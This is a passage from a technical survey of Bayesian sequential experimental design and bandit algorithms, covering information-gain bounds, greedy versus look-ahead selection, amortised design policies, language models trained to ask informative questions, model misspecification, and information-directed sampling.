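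The number of contrasts must grow exponentially with the gain, and a cap of 15 nats requires more than three million contrasts. Drawing contrasts from an approximate posterior removes the cap. Other lower bounds train a neural network to approximate the ratio of probabilities. Some of these have no cap, but their estimates vary widely when the gain is large. Nested Monte Carlo gives an upper bound in expectation, so researchers often compute it alongside the contrastive bound to see the gap between them.

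A bound on information gain can also speed up the search for the best design. If the settings are continuous, a single run of gradient ascent can both improve the design and tighten the bound, without accurately estimating the gain of any one design. Following the gradient of a biased estimate, by contrast, can lead to the wrong design.

### When adapting to results helps

Suppose the experimenter takes several measurements and sees each result before choosing the next. The total expected information gain is the sum of the expected gains at each step, whatever rule the experimenter uses to choose the measurements. This chain rule holds because the ratio of the final posterior to the prior is the product of the ratios of each new posterior to the previous one, with the intermediate terms canceling. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the expected gains.

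In the linear-Gaussian model with known noise, adapting to outcomes has no advantage over the best fixed plan, because the posterior covariance doesn't depend on the outcomes. Any adaptive rule produces some list of measurements, and its expected gain is the average gain of the lists it might produce. That average can't exceed the gain of the best single list, which the experimenter could have chosen at the start.

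If the noise levels are unknown, early results can be useful even in a linear model. An experimenter who wants a low total variance for two quantities can find out which is noisier and devote more of the remaining measurements to it.

Adapting can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a cable is broken at one of 1,024 positions, and each test shows which side of a chosen point the break is on. Testing the middle of the remaining stretch each time finds the break in ten tests, while a plan fixed in advance must test all 1,023 dividing points to guarantee the answer. The saving depends on which tests are available. If a test could show whether the break was in any chosen set of positions, ten tests chosen in advance would be enough, one for each binary digit of the position's number.

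### Where greedy selection fails

Greedy selection, which always takes the measurement with the largest immediate gain, can perform very badly. Suppose two bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and you want to know whether they differ. You can read either bit exactly, or use a device that compares them and is right 60% of the time.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether two random bits match, and can either read one bit at a time or use a device that compares them and is right 60% of the time. Reading one bit gives no information about whether they match, because the other is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. One comparison gives 0.03 bits, so a greedy experimenter, who always picks the measurement with the highest immediate information gain, uses the device. Reading one bit would still give no information after that, so they keep using the device, and it takes about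 65 comparisons before the majority answer is right 95% of the time. Two comparisons give 0.06 bits in total, while reading both bits settles the question. An experimenter who looks two steps ahead finds this plan, because reading either bit raises the information gained by reading the other from 0 to 1 bit.

Obando, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* that full look-ahead with adaptation is at least as good as greedy selection or any plan fixed in advance. Neither greedy selection nor a fixed plan is always better than the other. Greedy selection is far better for the broken cable, and a fixed plan is far better for the two bits.

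Huan and colleagues describe a simulation that compares a fixed plan, greedy selection and a look-ahead method. A sensor moves through a drifting plume of contaminant and takes four measurements to learn the position, strength and size of the source. The score is the information gained minus a penalty for movement. The best fixed plan scored 2.86 on average, greedy selection 3.06 and the look-ahead method 3.44. The greedy sensor tended to move toward the latest estimate of the source's position. The fixed plan allowed for the plume's drift but couldn't be changed in response to the readings.

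In 2011, Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause proved a guarantee for greedy selection when the score is adaptive submodular, meaning that the expected benefit of a measurement never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. If measurements also never lower the score on average, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the average score of the best adaptive rule with the same number of measurements. The proof follows the one for fixed sets, with averages taken over the possible results.

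Information gain doesn't always meet this condition, even when the aim is to learn every unknown in the model. Suppose you are 90% sure that the earlier coin is biased towards heads rather than tails. The first toss has an expected gain of 0.15 nats, but if it comes up tails, the second has an expected gain of 0.37 nats because the two directions of bias are now equally likely.

For yes-or-no questions with reliable answers, a score closely related to information gain meets this condition. The score is the expected prior probability of the hypotheses a question rules out. If the remaining hypotheses that imply "yes" have total prior probability a, and those that imply "no" have total prior probability b, the score is 2ab/(a + b). Ruling out hypotheses can only lower a and b, which can only lower the score, so no question becomes more valuable later. The highest-scoring question splits the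 remaining probability most evenly and also has the largest information gain. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the average number of questions that greedy selection needs is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

### Training a policy before the experiment

Exact look-ahead works backwards. For every state of knowledge the experiment could reach, it finds the best last measurement, then the best one before that, and so on. With ten possible measurements, two outcomes each and ten steps, there are about ten trillion branches, and each needs its own posterior, so exact look-ahead is possible only for very small problems.

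Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, does the computation before the experiment begins. It trains a neural network, the policy, whose input is the list of measurements and results so far and whose output is the next measurement. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value θ₀ from the prior.
2. Simulate a whole experiment in which the policy chooses each measurement and the model produces the results.
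3. Compare the probability of the whole record under θ₀ with its average probability under θ₀ and L contrasts.
4. Adjust the network to increase the logarithm of this ratio.

The average logarithm of this ratio is the contrastive bound for the entire sequence. By the chain rule, this objective rewards a measurement that provides little information by itself but makes later ones informative. During the real experiment, choosing a measurement takes one pass through the network and doesn't require computing a posterior. The cap of log(L + 1) now applies to the estimate of the sequence's total gain, so long or very informative experiments need many contrasts.

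According to *TestBED* (2026), a software toolkit for Bayesian design, the key idea is to use the record itself in place of an approximate posterior, but people often confuse this idea with details of the original program, such as the type of network. *TestBED* lists six later methods that share the idea. One of them, iDAD, handles simulators that can't output probabilities. Another, Step-DAD, keeps refining the policy during the experiment.

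Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained policies for systems whose equations are known but whose parameters are not. In a simulated bioreactor, the policy's posterior error was about 30% lower than that of the best fixed design. For an electric motor, the policy chose each step in 24 microseconds, about 300 times faster than the 7.4 milliseconds taken by a method that recalculates during the experiment. This speed matters because each step must be chosen while the motor is running.

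Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, trained a policy to choose experiments that identify which of many factors affect a product. Twelve factors with two levels each have 4,096 combinations, far too many to test. The policy aims only to learn which factors matter. The researchers analytically integrate the effect sizes and noise out of the training objective, so the contrastive samples need to cover only the possible sets of active factors. The method matched or beat the strongest non-adaptive Bayesian design, with the largest gains when the budget was small relative to the number of factors. During training, policies could end up choosing nearly the same combination at every step, so the researchers added a penalty on extreme network outputs.

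Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error using rewards, is another way to train it. Blau and colleagues split the contrastive bound into a reward for each step. Their method doesn't need to differentiate through the simulated experiment, so it can handle measurements chosen from a list of separate options. Huan and colleagues compare a related method with approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the value of each state of knowledge and then solves an optimisation problem for every choice. On a test problem where the best possible score is 0.783, both scored about 0.775. Training took 24 seconds with reinforcement learning and 837 seconds with dynamic programming, which then needed nearly seven hours for testing.

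Obando and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose the patterns for a camera with a single light detector, which photographs a scene by shining a series of on-off patterns on it. With 64 pixels there are about 10¹⁹ possible patterns. One of their policies assigns a probability to every pattern, which is feasible only for tiny images. Another assigns each pixel a probability of being lit, so it outputs only one number per pixel. They warn that a policy trained on too few simulated experiments will fit those cases instead of learning a good general rule.

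### Language models that choose questions

A language model can also act as the experimenter, with a question as the measurement and the answer as the outcome. In BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues introduced in 2025, the language model generates hypotheses that fit the answers so far, proposes questions, and predicts the answers under each hypothesis. BED-LLM then asks the question with the highest estimated information gain, and repeats these steps before each new question.

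In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) did this calculation during training. They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model, to play Twenty Questions with animals as the hidden targets. In each training example, the model received a partly played game, wrote out some reasoning and asked a question. Its reward was the question's expected information gain over a fixed list of 200 equally likely animals. A larger model, GPT-5, supplied the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal. With so few hypotheses and answers, the researchers could calculate the gain over the list exactly, without nested Monte Carlo.

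They tested each version on 50 games, repeated three times, with animals that were on the list but had never been training targets. The table shows the results for different kinds of reward.

| Reward used in training | Gain per question (nats) | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over 200 animals | 0.330 | 43.3% |
| Gain from the answer actually given, 200 animals | 0.290 | 34.0% |
| Expected gain over 100 animals | 0.330 | 41.3% |
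| Expected gain over 100 mammals | 0.245 | 16.7% |

A question that split the remaining animals evenly between "yes" and "no" would gain 0.69 nats, so the best version was still far from ideal play. Rewarding the expected gain, averaged over all animals and answers, usually worked better than rewarding the actual gain from one answer, which depends partly on luck. The exception was guessing celebrities, where rewarding the actual gain solved 23.3% of games and rewarding the expected gain solved 17.3%.

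The trained model solved more games than the untrained one on animals, plants, celebrities and countries, although it had trained only on animals. Letting the untrained model reason before each question lowered its solve rate in all four categories. BED-LLM did only slightly better than the untrained model with reasoning, did worse than the trained model in most categories, and took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 for the trained model. Kriz and colleagues attribute BED-LLM's weak results to the small model's poor estimates of which targets are plausible and how they would answer.

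They also tried the approach on Medi-Q, a test in which the model questions a simulated patient to help diagnose them. For this, they trained the model on guessing games about diseases in three specialties. After five questions, a separate copy of GPT-5 chose a diagnosis based on the conversation.

| Cases | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 95 in dermatology, with diagnoses not used in training | 90.5% | 94.7% |
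| 92 in specialties not used in training | 84.8% | 90.2% |

The improvements are four and five more correct cases. They are encouraging but small, given standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points on each figure.

Most of this training used a reward for the next question only. To test look-ahead, Kriz and colleagues built a diagnosis game that resembles the two-bit problem. There are 32 possible diseases and 24 tests, but only eight tests work in any one patient. A 25th test shows which eight work but gives no information about the disease. They trained one small model on the gain from the next test and another on the gain from the next two.

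| Tests taken | Solved with one-step reward | Solved with two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model trained with the two-step reward learned to start with the test that gives no information about the disease by itself. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the one-step reward gives no reward for that test, so the one-step model's failure comes from its objective.

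In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead mattered much less. When GPT-5 proposed several questions early in a game, the one with the largest immediate information gain was also the best over two to five questions only 20% to 40% of the time. But choosing the first question by its value over two questions left about 26 possible animals after two questions, compared with 28 when choosing by immediate gain. Training with a two-step reward raised the gain over three questions by only 0.012 nats per question.

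### When the model is wrong

Every method in this section simulates results from an assumed model. If the model is wrong, adaptive design can steer the experiment away from the measurements that would reveal the error.

Suppose an experimenter measuring the substance that decays as e^(−θt) doesn't know that the instrument adds a constant 0.1 to every reading. The true rate is 1. The experimenter always measures at time 1/θ, using the current estimate of θ, because that time would be best if the estimate were correct. If they start at time 1, the average reading is 0.47, which gives an estimated rate of 0.76, so they move to time 1.32. The average reading there is 0.37, which gives the same estimate, so they keep measuring at that time. More readings make the estimate more precise, but it remains 24% too low. The model still fits the readings, because some rate can always fit the average reading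 at a single time.

Rainforth and colleagues explain that an adaptive experiment can get stuck taking similar measurements because a Bayesian posterior expresses uncertainty within the model but not about the model itself. Their extreme example is linear regression, where measuring at the ends of the input range gives the most information about the coefficients, whatever the prior. They add that little research has examined exactly how such failures happen, and that only a few practical remedies exist.

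The mammal results in the Twenty Questions table show the same problem in a learned policy. When the list contains only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" has no expected information gain, so training never rewards it. The model trained only on mammals did much worse than the untrained model when the target was not a mammal, and it also did worse on mammals than the model trained on a wider range of animals. Training on a longer list can help with targets outside it. Going from 100 to 200 animals barely changed the results on animals but raised the share of plants solved from 28.0% to 40.7%.

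The most direct fix is to include the suspected error in the model. In the decay example, allowing for an unknown constant leads to the plan given earlier, with half the readings at time 0 and half at 1/θ. The readings at time 0 then average 1.1 instead of 1, which reveals the constant. If there is no constant, the standard error for the rate is twice as large as it could have been.

This works only for errors that the experimenter thought of. A more general safeguard is to choose some measurements without using the model. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten of a hundred readings are taken at time 5. With a rate of 0.76, the model predicts an average of 0.02 there, but the true average is 0.11, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. If the model had been right, using ten readings this way would have reduced the information about the rate by about 10%.

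Another remedy is to change how the model is updated with the data. Rainforth and colleagues note that active learning researchers commonly update their models in ways that aren't Bayesian. Analysing the data later with a correct model also avoids a false conclusion, since a Bayesian analysis remains valid even if the measurements were chosen using a wrong model. But the later analysis can't recover information the experiment never collected. For example, if all the readings are at time 1.32, even the correct model can't separate the decay rate from the constant.

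A policy trained in advance is trained only on records that the assumed model can produce, so it may also choose poor measurements when real results look different. The experiment includes no posterior calculation that might reveal the mismatch. Step-DAD refines the policy during the experiment, which can help when the prior gave too little probability to the true parameter values. It still relies on the same model, so it wouldn't find the missing constant.

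## Explore while earning rewards: bandit problems

Measurements often have consequences beyond the effort they take and the knowledge they produce. A doctor learns about a new treatment by giving it to a patient who needs to get well, and a shop that tests a price loses money if the price is wrong. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one action in each round and sees a noisy reward for that action alone. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and researchers often call the actions arms.

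The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If the best action gives an average reward of 2 and the learner spends ten rounds on one that averages 1.5, regret grows by 5. A learner who always takes the action that looks best so far may settle on a poor one, and a learner who keeps testing all actions equally keeps losing reward on the worse ones. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

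Someone who only cares about the final choice can ignore rewards along the way. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, explains that low regret leads to a good final choice but the reverse is false. If the average loss per round is 0.01, an action drawn at random from the rounds already played also has an expected loss of 0.01. But a learner can spend every round on poor, informative actions and finish knowing which action is best.

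### The exploration bonus is a prediction variance

In a linear bandit, action x has an average reward of f(x)ᵀθ, so every trial is a measurement in the linear model. One popular rule is optimism. The learner computes, for each action, the highest average reward that the data leave plausible, and takes the action where this upper confidence bound (UCB) is largest. Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, use a bound that, for noise with variance 1, is

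f(x)ᵀθ̂ + √β · √(f(x)ᵀV⁻¹f(x)), where V = I + Σ f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

V is the information matrix plus an identity matrix, which acts like a weak prior and keeps V invertible. The second term, the exploration bonus, is √β times the square root of the prediction variance from design theory. With β = 0 the rule is greedy, and with a very large β it always picks the point where the prediction variance is largest, as Wynn's algorithm does.

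Suppose two unrelated actions have estimated rewards of 0.5 after 100 trials and 0.4 after 4 trials, and √β is 2. The bonuses are 2/√101 ≈ 0.2 and 2/√5 ≈ 0.9, so the upper bounds are about 0.7 and 1.3. The learner therefore takes the second action, which it knows less about.

If θ has length at most 1, setting √β to 1 + √(2 log(1/δ) + log det V) makes the bounds hold in all rounds at once with probability 1 − δ. When they hold, the chosen action's upper bound is at least the best action's true reward, because the optimistic rule picks the action with the highest upper bound. The chosen action's true reward is at most two bonuses below its upper bound, so the loss in the round is at most twice that action's bonus.

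### How much there is to learn in total

Regret now depends on how quickly the prediction variances of the chosen actions shrink. Let dₜ be the variance f(x)ᵀV⁻¹f(x) of the action chosen in round t, just before the trial. As in greedy selection, the trial multiplies det V by 1 + dₜ. Taking logarithms and adding up T rounds gives

Σ log(1 + dₜ) = log(det V_T / det V₀),

where V₀ is the matrix at the start and V_T the matrix at the end. For any d between 0 and 1, log(1 + d) is at least d/2. If no variance exceeds 1, then

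Σ dₜ ≤ 2 log(det V_T / det V₀).

*Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves this part in the same few lines. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the trace of V_T is at most p + T. A matrix with a given trace has its largest determinant when all p eigenvalues are equal, so

Σ dₜ ≤ 2p log(1 + T/p).

This is the elliptical potential lemma, which *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) states in a similar explicit form. With five features, the variances add up to at most 53 over 1,000 rounds and at most 76 over 10,000. Whatever rule a learner follows, it can't keep finding actions whose rewards are very uncertain. Under a Gaussian prior with identity covariance, log(det V_T / det V₀) is twice the information gained about θ, so the variances add up to at most four times that gain.

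The loss in each round is at most two bonuses, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total regret is at most 2√β · √(T Σ dₜ). The lemma limits Σ dₜ, and β grows like p log T, so this bound is of order p√T log T and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

According to *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020), Auer's 2002 analysis of linear bandits used a similar argument. The condition that no variance exceeds 1 matters when the learner starts with very little knowledge. If V₀ is 0.01 times the identity, the first variance can be 100, while log(1 + 100) is only 4.6. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) handles this by multiplying the limit by the largest possible variance, which is large here. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) removes the lemma's requirement that V₀ be at least the identity.

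### Drop poor actions in phases

With 1,000 actions and 5 features, the equivalence theorem shows that a G-optimal design reduces the largest prediction variance to 5σ²/n, however many actions there are. After 500 trials, the prediction variance for every action is at most 1% of the noise variance. The design needs at most 15 of the 1,000 actions, so rounding it to whole trials raises this limit to 1.03% at most. Testing each action separately to the same precision would take 100,000 trials.

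An elimination algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute a G-optimal design for the remaining actions and carry it out.
2. Estimate θ from the trials of this phase alone.
3. Drop every action whose estimated reward is too far below the best estimate for the errors to explain.
4. Start again with four times as many trials.

With Gaussian noise, there is a 95% probability that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.41σ of their true values after the first phase. The learner can therefore drop any action whose estimate is more than 0.82σ below the highest. Every remaining action then has a true mean within 1.64σ of the best, which limits the expected loss on each of the next 2,000 trials. A phase four times as long has half the loss per trial, so its total loss only doubles, and the overall regret is of order √T.

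The phases also make ordinary confidence intervals valid, because no choice within a phase depends on that phase's rewards. Here the intervals extend about 4.1 standard errors on each side, whereas the formula for an adaptive learner allows the corresponding multiplier, √β, to reach 6.4 after 500 rounds with 5 features. Kirschner and colleagues note that the best elimination algorithms have regret of order √(pT log K) for K actions, which is better than p√T log T unless K is exponentially large.

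*Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) uses the same idea when the total number of trials is fixed and only the final choice counts. If every action has its own parameter, the G-optimal design tests all remaining actions equally often, and the method becomes Sequential Halving, an older algorithm that drops half the remaining actions after each round.

### To find the best action, estimate differences

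A learner looking for the best action needs to estimate the differences between rewards, but G-optimality minimizes the largest variance among the estimates of individual rewards. Suppose two actions have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and 0.99 for the second. After n trials of the first action, the estimate of its reward has variance σ²/n, but the estimate of the difference between the two rewards has variance 0.0001σ²/n.

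Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, therefore proposed the XY design, which minimises the largest value of

(f(x) − f(x′))ᵀM⁻¹(f(x) − f(x′))

over all pairs of actions. The learner stops when one action's estimated lead over every other exceeds the error in that difference. The variance of a difference is never more than four times the largest prediction variance, so a G-optimal design is good enough in the worst case, but the XY design can be better by any factor.

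Their standard example has three actions. The noise has variance 1, and θ is (2, 0), which the learner doesn't know.

| Action | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.99995, 0.01) | 1.9999 |

If the actions were unrelated, the learner would drop B early and divide the remaining trials between A and C. Here, n trials divided that way estimate the difference between A and C with a variance of 4/n. But A and C differ almost only in how they depend on the second parameter, which B measures directly, so using nearly all the trials on B reduces the variance to about 0.0001/n. To get the standard error down to a quarter of the gap, the learner needs 6.4 billion trials of A and C, or about 160,000 trials if nearly all are of B.

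Someone who earns the rewards would judge this differently, because the trials of B lose about 320,000 in total reward and choosing A over C gains 0.0001 per round. Recovering the loss would take about 3.2 billion rounds.

To identify the best action, the ideal allocation considers the difference between that action and each alternative, and minimises the largest ratio of the estimated difference's variance to the squared gap. Nobody can compute this allocation in advance, because the gaps are unknown. Soare and colleagues approximate it in phases. Each phase uses an XY design for the differences among the actions not yet ruled out, but may still try the others. In simulations of this example with 2 to 10 parameters, adding parameters hardly changed the number of trials the phased method needed, but steadily increased the number for the fixed G and XY designs. A version that adapted after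 every trial did no better than the fixed designs, because it needed wider confidence intervals, which cancelled the benefit of adapting.

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019) treats problems where the actions the learner can test differ from those it must choose among, and gives an algorithm with matching upper and lower bounds. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) also uses the XY criterion, to find every action nearly as good as the best. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) argues that choosing XY over G matters even more in its setting, where the estimates come from centred features.

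### Squared regret per unit of information

Optimism and XY designs each serve one of the two aims, earning and learning. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy combined them in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*. The learner has a prior over θ and updates it after each round. For each action a it computes two numbers:

- Δ(a), the expected regret of taking a once
- g(a), the expected information gain about which action is best.

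Information-directed sampling (IDS) then chooses the probabilities π for the next action that minimise the information ratio

(Σ π(a)Δ(a))² / Σ π(a)g(a).

The ratio is a convex function of the probabilities, and some mix of at most two actions always minimises it, so a program only has to search over pairs. Suppose a safe action has an expected regret of 0.1 and a gain of 0.01 nats, and a risky one has an expected regret of 0.5 and a gain of 0.3 nats. Their ratios are 1 and 0.83. Taking the risky action 18% of the time and the safe one otherwise gives a ratio of 0.48, lower than either action alone.

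The reason for the square appears in the regret bound. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the expected regret in each round is at most √(Γg), where g is that round's expected gain. The gains can't add up to more than the initial entropy H of the best action's identity, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected regret over T rounds is at most

√(ΓHT).

Russo and Van Roy derived limits on Γ for rewards whose range is at most 1. The table applies them to 10,000 rounds and 1,000 actions that are equally likely to be best.

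| What a trial reveals | Largest ratio Γ | Limit on expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards of all actions | 1/2 | 186 |
| A reward that is linear in 5 features | 5/2 | 416 |
| Only the chosen action's reward | 500 | 5,877 |

These limits come from an analysis of Thompson sampling, a simpler rule that draws one θ from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that θ were true. They therefore hold for both rules and can't show that IDS is better.

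### Why the target is the best action and not every parameter

A learner could instead collect information about all of θ. Russo and Van Roy show what can go wrong, using the example of a website that may display any number of its n products. The customer picks their favourite of the products on display, and the reward is 1 if that is their favourite overall, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. Displaying everything is always best, so the learner doesn't need to know the customer's preferences to choose the best display.

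Suppose there are 1,000 products and the learner maximises the expected reward plus 0.2 for each nat of information about the customer's full ranking. In the first round it displays everything and discovers the favourite. Displaying everything again would reveal nothing new, so it hides the favourite to find the runner-up. It continues hiding the products it has already ranked for about 850 rounds, while the reward falls towards zero. IDS displays everything in every round, because the best action is already known and its identity therefore has no entropy.

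BALD and EPIG differ in the same way when choosing labels. Information about θ is still useful because it is often easier to calculate, and Russo and Van Roy prove a similar regret bound for it, using the entropy of θ instead of the entropy of the best action, which is usually smaller.

### Where optimism and Thompson sampling fail

UCB and Thompson sampling only take actions that might be the best. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of K actions pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An additional action pays 1/(2k) if the winner is number k, so it never pays the most but always identifies the winner. UCB and Thompson sampling never take it. With K = 1,000, they lose about 500 in reward on average as they try the other actions one at a time. IDS takes the additional action once and then always takes the winner.

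Another example resembles the broken cable. Exactly one of d features has value 1 and the others 0, and an action can put its whole weight on one feature or spread it equally over several. IDS spreads the weight over half of the remaining features, and whether the reward is positive shows which half contains the right one. It finds the right feature among 1,024 in ten rounds. Spreading the weight has the same expected reward as trying a single feature. The best action puts all its weight on the right feature, so UCB and Thompson sampling only try single features and may need over a thousand rounds. The initial information ratio is 1.4 for IDS and 129 for Thompson sampling.

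The knowledge gradient, which values a trial by how much it improves the next decision, has a different weakness. Suppose one action has a known average reward of 1/2, and another has an average reward of 3/4 with probability 0.2 and 1/4 otherwise. A single success raises the probability that the uncertain action is the better one to only 43%, too low to change the decision. The knowledge gradient therefore gives the trial no value and chooses the known action forever. IDS always tries the uncertain action with some probability, because several successes together could change the decision.

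This example also shows why IDS randomizes. A deterministic rule that depends only on current beliefs must fail here for some prior. Once it picks the known action, which gives no information, the beliefs stay the same and it keeps picking that action. If it never picks the known action, it keeps picking the uncertain one even when that one is bad.

### Variance in place of entropy

The gain g(a) can be hard to compute. Variance-based IDS replaces it with

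v(a) = Var(E[reward of a | which action is best]),

the variance in an action's expected reward that comes from not knowing which action is best. By the Pinsker link, g(a) is at least 2v(a) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the limits in the table for linear and for unrelated actions still hold.

In a linear bandit, v(a) = f(a)ᵀLf(a), where L is the covariance matrix of the average θ given each possible best action. The learner can estimate L by sampling many values of θ from the posterior, grouping them by which action is best, averaging within each group, and computing the covariance of the group averages, weighted by group size. The prediction variance has the same form, f(a)ᵀSf(a), where S is the posterior covariance. By the law of total variance, v(a) is never larger than the prediction variance, since it leaves out the uncertainty that doesn't bear on the choice.

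For example, let the actions have features (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), and let the two parameters in θ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 100 and 1. The first parameter is a baseline that all actions share, and the sign of the second determines which action is best. The diagonal entries of L are then 0 for the baseline and 0.64 for the second parameter. The action (1, 0) has a prediction variance of 100, but its v is 0 because its mean reward depends only on the baseline, so observing it doesn't help identify the best action. The other two actions have a v of 0.64.

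### Simulations

Russo and Van Roy also compared the rules on three ordinary problems that suit the older methods. Two had ten unrelated actions and ran for 1,000 rounds, one with yes-or-no rewards and the other with Gaussian rewards. The third was a linear bandit with 30 actions and 5 features. The table gives the average regret over simulated runs.

| Method | Yes-or-no rewards | Gaussian rewards | Linear |
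|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based IDS | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| UCB from posterior quantiles | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| UCB with the bonus used in proofs | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| UCB with a tuned bonus | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| Knowledge gradient, many trials ahead | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

Russo and Van Roy also ran IDS with the exact information gain on the yes-or-no problem, where it scored 18.0, about the same as the variance version. A bonus large enough for the proofs to hold causes far too much exploration in practice. For the Gaussian and linear problems, they tuned the bonus on the problem itself, which a learner facing a new problem can't do, and the knowledge gradient method used the known number of rounds.

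Average regret doesn't show how much the runs varied. On the Gaussian problem, variance-based IDS had a lower median regret than Thompson sampling (39 versus 62), but its regret exceeded 158 in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling. Someone who gets only one run and wants to avoid a very bad result might prefer Thompson sampling.

IDS is also much slower than Thompson sampling. For the yes-or-no problem, it took 11 milliseconds per decision with 10 actions and 186 milliseconds with 70, while Thompson sampling took about 0.03 milliseconds.

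### Very long runs

When the number of rounds n is very large, any learner that does reasonably well on every problem must have a regret of at least c log n. In the linear bandit with noise variance 1, c is the answer to a design problem. The experimenter chooses how often to take each action, in multiples of log n, to minimise regret. For every other action, the variance of its estimated difference from the best action must be at most half the squared gap, divided by log n. Taking the best action adds no regret. The solution is close to the ideal allocation for finding the best action, except that each trial is weighted by the reward it loses.

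If action C in the earlier example is (0.995, 0.01) instead, its mean reward is 1.99 and its gap is 0.01. Ruling C out requires 2 log n units of information about the second parameter. One trial of B supplies one unit and adds 2 to the regret, while one trial of C supplies 0.0001 units and adds 0.01, or 100 per unit. The best plan tries B about 2 log n times, so its regret is about 4 log n. A UCB rule with √β = √(2 log n) stops trying B after about ½ log n trials, when the upper bound for B falls below 2. It has to get the remaining 1.5 log n units from C, which adds about 150 log n to its regret.

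Lattimore and Szepesvári proved in 2017 that neither optimism nor Thompson sampling reaches the constant c in linear bandits. Kirschner and colleagues designed a version of IDS that does, and it needs no prior. It estimates an action's regret as the highest upper confidence bound minus the action's estimated reward. To measure information gain, it considers each alternative to the action that currently looks best and finds the parameter values closest to the current estimate under which that alternative would be better. An action gains more information the better it separates these values from the current estimate. Once the data rule out every alternative at the required confidence, the algorithm takes the action that looks best and ignores the resulting data.

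Its regret is at most of order p√n log n on any problem and approaches c log n in the long run. In experiments it was competitive with UCB over moderate runs and could be much better over very long ones. However, the remaining terms in the long-run bound can grow exponentially as the smallest gap shrinks, so c log n may approximate the regret well only after an enormous number of rounds.

*Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025) notes that versions of IDS that choose actions without randomizing usually need less computation, keep the same regret bounds, and performed as well or better in simulations. This is consistent with the argument for randomness, which covered only rules that depend on beliefs alone. Confidence bounds can also widen with the number of rounds, so a non-random rule that uses them can return to an action it had abandoned.

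For unrelated actions, Russo and Van Roy left open whether their original IDS reaches the best long-run constant. Their simulation with three actions over 10,000 rounds suggested that it does.

### The limits of a one-step rule

IDS considers only the next observation. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, measured the resulting loss of reward on problems small enough to solve exactly. There, the learner bets on one of two coins, future rewards count for slightly less than present ones, and there are only two possibilities for which coin is better.

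If one coin wins with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, tossing either coin is equally informative about which is which. IDS then tosses the coin that looks better, which is optimal. The expected regret stays below 1.25 wins however long the game lasts.

When one coin is known to be fair and the other is either better or worse, only the uncertain coin gives information. In this case, information-directed sampling was too greedy and abandoned the uncertain coin sooner than the optimal policy did. Its regret was higher than the optimal policy's, though both grew logarithmically with the length of the game.

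Hirling and colleagues also varied the balance between exploring and earning rewards by minimising regret / information^(1 − α). Standard IDS uses α = 1/2, α = 1 gives the greedy policy, and α = 0 minimises regret per nat of information. Setting α = 0 beat the standard version on most of their problems, but on some it explored too much, especially in longer games. How the best α depends on the problem is an open question.

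Other problems need a different exponent because their feedback is too poor for any learner to keep regret to order √n. In *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, Lattimore and György (2020) extended the regret bound to these problems. They found that IDS still comes within a constant factor of the bound when it uses the square of the regret rather than, for example, the cube. They also showed that the same ratios limit the regret of another family of algorithms when an adversary chooses the rewards, a case that a Bayesian prior doesn't cover.

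*Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* (Xu, Shim and colleagues, 2022) applied IDS to searches in which each candidate can be tested only once, because rediscovering something earns nothing. On real data, IDS found about 20% more plausible conditions for chemical reactions than random choice and simple bandit rules. They concluded that IDS has no theoretical advantage for plain linear models, because existing algorithms already use the linear structure well. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) adapted the ratio to rewards with several objectives, and *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) adapted it to actions linked by cause and effect.

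## Explore an environment in which actions change what comes next

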